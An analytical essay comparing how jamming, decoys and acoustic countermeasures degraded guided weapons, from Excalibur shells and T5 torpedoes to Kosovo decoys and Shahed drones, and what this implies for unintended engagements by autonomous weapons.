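### Excalibur shells in Ukraine

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that uses satellite signals to steer itself. People choose its target, but nobody corrects its course after firing. In March 2024 Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, told Congress that the shell hit its targets 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, and 6% of the time six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. Isegoria's *the peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024) quotes the statement.

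A Ukrainian study covered nearly 3,000 shells fired on the Kherson, Kharkiv and Bakhmut fronts between December 2022 and August 2023, with a hit rate that started at 55%, according to Kyiv Post's summary of a New York Times article. Sun Journal reports that The Washington Post obtained confidential Ukrainian assessments in which the rate fell below 10% over a period of months.

The accounts agree that the shell lost most of its accuracy, but the six-week figure is doubtful. Outsiders also cannot check the Ukrainian data, because both reports behind the news coverage are confidential. Ukraine was asking its allies for better weapons, which gave it a reason to emphasise jamming. But two artillery commanders told reporters that the army had stopped using the affected weapons, according to The Japan Times (2024), and it is unlikely to have done so if they still worked.

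A hit rate also depends on the size of the target. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* reports that jamming makes JDAMs, American guided bombs, less accurate without stopping them from working. A weapon that lands 30 metres off target will miss a howitzer but may still hit a large depot.

### German acoustic torpedoes

The T5 torpedo steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers. Germany first used it on 20–22 September 1943, against two Atlantic convoys. According to *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, a US Navy study, the German navy claimed to have sunk 12 escorts, but the Allies lost three, at least two of them to the T5.

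The Allies had known since early 1943 that such a torpedo was coming, and an American noise-maker was in production by July. It consisted of two steel bars that clattered together as a ship towed them through the water, making far more noise than the ship. By the end of the year, escorts could tow one or two noise-makers about 200 yards behind them. The countermeasure was in general use only about three months after the T5 entered service, but the Allies had been preparing for months before that.

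The Navy study lists 51 probable T5 hits by the end of the war in Europe:

| Situation of the ship | Anti-submarine ships hit | Merchant ships hit |
|---|---|---|
| Towing a noise-maker | 7 | 0 |
| Moving at under 9 knots, which made it quieter | 3 | 1 |
| Probably using no countermeasure | 22 | 18 |

NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, lists 640 T5s as used in the war, so 51 hits would be a hit rate of 8%. That figure does not show whether the hit rate changed after the noise-makers were introduced. According to the Navy study, Allied records cannot show this either, because they omit most of the torpedoes that missed.

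Ships with noise-makers took seven hits and ships without countermeasures took 22, but these counts don't show how well the noise-makers worked unless we know how many torpedoes the Germans fired at each group. The noise-makers cut the hit rate by about two-thirds if half the torpedoes were aimed at ships that had them, but made almost no difference if only a quarter were. U-boat captains also reportedly had orders not to fire a T5 near a noise-maker unless they were almost directly behind the target. If they obeyed, the noise-makers also prevented some attacks, which the hit rate would not reflect.

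In October 1944 the Americans ran captured T5 torpedoes 20 times against ships towing noise-makers. Measurements of how the torpedo detected sound had suggested that it might pass over a noise-maker and carry on to the ship, but the torpedoes swung so widely from side to side that none passed directly over one. The Allies exploited this failure for more than a year before engineers found its cause, after the war. Close to the noise-maker's clattering bars, the torpedo could no longer detect whether the sound came from the left or the right, so it kept turning until it was well off course.

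### Decoys in Kosovo

During NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999, Serbian forces made fake tanks from logs and old lorry wheels. They also built a fake bridge out of plastic sheeting, 300 metres from a real one, and NATO "destroyed" it many times, according to The Independent.

After the war, a team of 35 experts visited 429 locations in Kosovo. NATO then reviewed 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. The results below come from The Independent.

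| Finding | Strikes |
|---|---|
| Team confirmed a destroyed vehicle on site | 26 |
| Several other sources supported the claim | 67 |
| Nobody could confirm the claim | 60 |
| Second report of the same hit | 19 |
| Target was a decoy | 9 |

Without the duplicates, there were 162 strikes, 6% of which hit decoys. If every unconfirmed strike also hit a decoy, the share would be 43%. The head of the assessment team pointed out that armies remove damaged vehicles for repair and spare parts, so the true figure is probably well below that. However, *How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato* (Fisk, 1999) reports that NATO officers counted 250 undamaged tanks leaving in the first stage of the withdrawal alone.

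Newsweek alleged in May 2000 that the US Air Force had suppressed a report showing far fewer successful strikes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) replies that Newsweek had obtained only a working draft, which the same magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* dates to 3 August 1999. Air & Space Forces Magazine is hardly a neutral source on the Air Force, but NATO had already acknowledged how little wreckage it found. The figures NATO announced in September 1999 included physical evidence of only 26 destroyed vehicles, 14 of them tanks, according to a British minister's answer in Hansard (2000). The serious disagreement is therefore over the 67 claims that rest on other evidence.

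A pilot writing for NDU Press (2019) saw more decoys as the war went on. The published totals do not list strikes by date, so they cannot show whether the decoys became more effective.

### Shahed drones

The Shahed is an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia builds in large numbers and launches at distant targets in Ukraine. Ukraine jams and spoofs its satellite navigation, and the Ukrainian air force calls a drone "lost" if it disappears without being shot down. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a US research group, compared counts from two attacks to show that such losses were increasing (Euromaidan Press, *ISW*, 2024).

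| | 2 October 2024 | 1–2 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | 105 | 110 |
| Shot down | 78 (74%) | 52 (47%) |
| Lost, reportedly to electronic warfare | 23 (22%) | 50 (45%) |
| Neither | 4 (4%) | 8 (7%) |

The share of drones lost doubled, but the share neither shot down nor lost did not fall. Without electronic warfare, guns and missiles might have shot down many of the drones it stopped. The counts also include cheap decoy drones, some of which may have crashed or run out of fuel without Ukrainian interference.

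The share of drones that hit something varies too much between attacks for two nights to be a good guide to two months. In December 2025 it ranged from 4.8% in one attack to 45% on another day (Anokhin, 2026, *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*).

The air force's later totals make it hard to extend the comparison to 2026. Trench Art's *Ukrainians Are Secretly Taking Control Of Russia's Shahed Drones* (2025) reports 417 drones "shot down or suppressed" in one attack that December, with no separate number for electronic warfare. Anokhin's monthly counts divide all launches into only hits and interceptions, so drones that jamming sent off course must be among the interceptions.

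| Month of 2025 | Launches, including decoys | Hits | Share that hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2,629 | 90 | 3.4% |
| February | 3,904 | 102 | 2.6% |
| March | 4,198 | 377 | 9.0% |
| April | 2,422 | 379 | 15.6% |
| May | 4,003 | 714 | 17.8% |
| June | 5,438 | 760 | 14.0% |
| July | 6,297 | 723 | 11.5% |
| August | 4,128 | 680 | 16.5% |
| September | 5,643 | 737 | 13.1% |
| October | 5,298 | 989 | 18.7% |
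| November | 5,447 | 826 | 15.2% |
| December | 5,131 | 886 | 17.3% |

The rise in spring 2025 is consistent with Russia overcoming some of the jamming. But Anokhin also attributes it to shorter routes, live cameras and, above all, the number of drones, which exhausted Ukraine's air defences.

### How long each advantage lasted

Designers can protect a weapon from jamming with an antenna that detects the direction of the interference and ignores signals from that direction. The receiver needs signals from at least four satellites and can often pick up more, so it can still work without those from part of the sky. RUSI notes that an enemy may respond with several jammers in different places. Russia has fitted Shaheds with 16-element antennas of this kind and was still obtaining modern ones in May 2026 despite reported Chinese export restrictions, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung,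 a German political foundation.

Another answer is to stop depending on satellite navigation. A drone can compare the ground below with stored images, or measure its own movements and calculate its position from those. But images are of little use over water or in fog, and small errors in measuring movement add up during a long flight.

Patt told Congress that a new weapon in Ukraine works best for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. The other cases suggest longer periods. Ukrainian evidence indicates that Excalibur's accuracy declined over several months. The Shaheds kept the higher hit rate they reached in April 2025 until at least the end of that year.

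By May 2026 that advantage may have gone. Euromaidan Press reported that Ukraine was intercepting 95% of Shaheds, which would put the hit rate at about 5%. The 95% needs confirmation, because Euromaidan Press also stated that Russia had previously lost only 12–15% of them, probably a slip for the share that got through. According to its article *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones*, small interceptor drones had become an important part of the defence, and Russia had begun fitting some Shaheds with jammers against them.

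Russia also changes its tactics more slowly than Patt's two weeks would suggest. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung found that since 2025 Russia had kept each pattern of air attack for three to six months. A force can still lose a vital service suddenly if one supplier controls it. SpaceX cut off Russian users of its Starlink satellite network in Ukraine on 1 February 2026, and the Institute for the Study of War judged that the cutoff was already making Russia's long-range attacks on Ukrainian supplies weaker than they had been in January.

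These periods probably make adaptation look faster than it usually is, because weapons that become ineffective within weeks get more attention from the press and Congress than weapons the enemy never counters.

### How much the failure rates changed

Only the Excalibur and Shahed figures allow a comparison between two dates.

| Comparison | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
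| Excalibur misses, Patt's figures | 30% | 94% | 3.1 |
| Excalibur misses, Ukrainian assessments | 45% | Over 90% | Over 2 |
| Shaheds lost to electronic warfare, two attacks in 2024 | 22% | 45% | 2.1 |
| Shaheds that failed to hit for any reason, January–February and October–December 2025 | 97% | 83% | 0.85 |

Changes in the failure rate understate the change in how many weapons were needed for each hit. On Patt's figures, an Excalibur crew had to fire almost 12 times as many shells for each hit, although the failure rate only tripled. At the end of 2025, Russia needed to launch just over a sixth as many Shaheds for each hit as at the start of the year, although the failure rate had fallen by only 15%.

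Multiplying the rate of unintended engagements by two or three on this evidence would be a mistake, because that rate has far more room to rise. A shell that already misses 30% of the time can miss at most 3.3 times as often, while an unintended engagement that happens once in 100,000 uses could in theory become up to 100,000 times as frequent.

The accident rate could also fall while misses increase. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 Excalibur shells miss before the enemy adapts and 940 miss afterwards. If 1% of the early misses harm civilians, there are three accidents. If the later misses scatter into a nearby town and 5% of them harm civilians, there are 47. If they land in empty fields and 0.1% harm civilians, there is about one. The 5% and 0.1% figures are invented, and the published hit rates do not show which is more realistic.

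Jamming also interferes with a weapon's ability to determine its position. A weapon that selects its own targets can misidentify them as well. The Kosovo decoys are closer to that problem, but they drew bombs towards logs and plastic sheeting. To cause an unintended engagement, an enemy would have to make a bus look like a tank, and the strike counts contain no evidence of how often that would work.

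### Drones that crossed borders

Jamming can send a drone off course and bring it down in a country that has no part in the war. On 24–25 November 2024, 38 Russian drones entered Belarus, a number that United24 Media calls unprecedented. ISW believes that Ukrainian electronic warfare can push Shaheds into Russian or Belarusian airspace. Jamming is therefore a likely reason many of the 38 entered Belarus, but some may have been following a planned route, and entering a country's airspace is not in itself an accident.

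The cause can remain in dispute even after an investigation begins. In September 2024 a Shahed drone carrying explosives crossed Belarus and crashed in eastern Latvia, hurting nobody. Latvia's armed forces said early on that it had probably not been aimed at their country. Jamming could explain why it ended up there, but so could a mechanical fault or a badly programmed route.

A year later, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland in one night. Belarus said that jamming had thrown drones off course, but Polish leaders considered the incursion deliberate. The most serious damage was to a house in the village of Wyryki. The newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported that a missile from a Polish fighter jet had hit it, and a Polish minister later said that everything pointed to that explanation. In that case, jamming contributed to the damage only if it had brought the drones there.

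These cases cannot provide an accident rate, because nobody has published how many drones electronic warfare diverted or where most of them fell. A fair count would also have to include the harm that diversion prevented. If spoofing steers a Russian drone away from a power station and into a field, the attack has failed for Russia, but the diversion may have prevented a blackout in a city.

### Weapons with human operators

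Human pilots bombed the false tanks in Kosovo, so keeping a person in control does not remove the risk of being fooled by decoys. The Independent reported that the logs looked just like the real thing from the air. NATO also attacked the false bridge repeatedly, which suggests that it was slow to learn from its mistakes.

Jamming can affect human-operated weapons more than autonomous ones. A pilot who flies a drone by radio loses control when the enemy blocks the link, but an autonomous drone can continue without it. The loss of Starlink hurt Russia because its operators relied on it to control drones at long range. Likewise, the jammers on the newer Shaheds are meant to disrupt Ukraine's interceptors, many of which have human pilots. Making drones more autonomous removes the vulnerable radio link, but it also removes the chance for a person to notice that the target is a decoy.

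Nobody has published a test comparing how well the same decoys fool pilots and software that selects targets. People can at least react to a failure once they notice it, as commanders did after Patriot shot down the Tornado. Ukraine's gunners stopped using Excalibur shells once they saw that most missed. NATO's pilots had less chance to learn in Kosovo because NATO could not check their results on the ground until the war ended.
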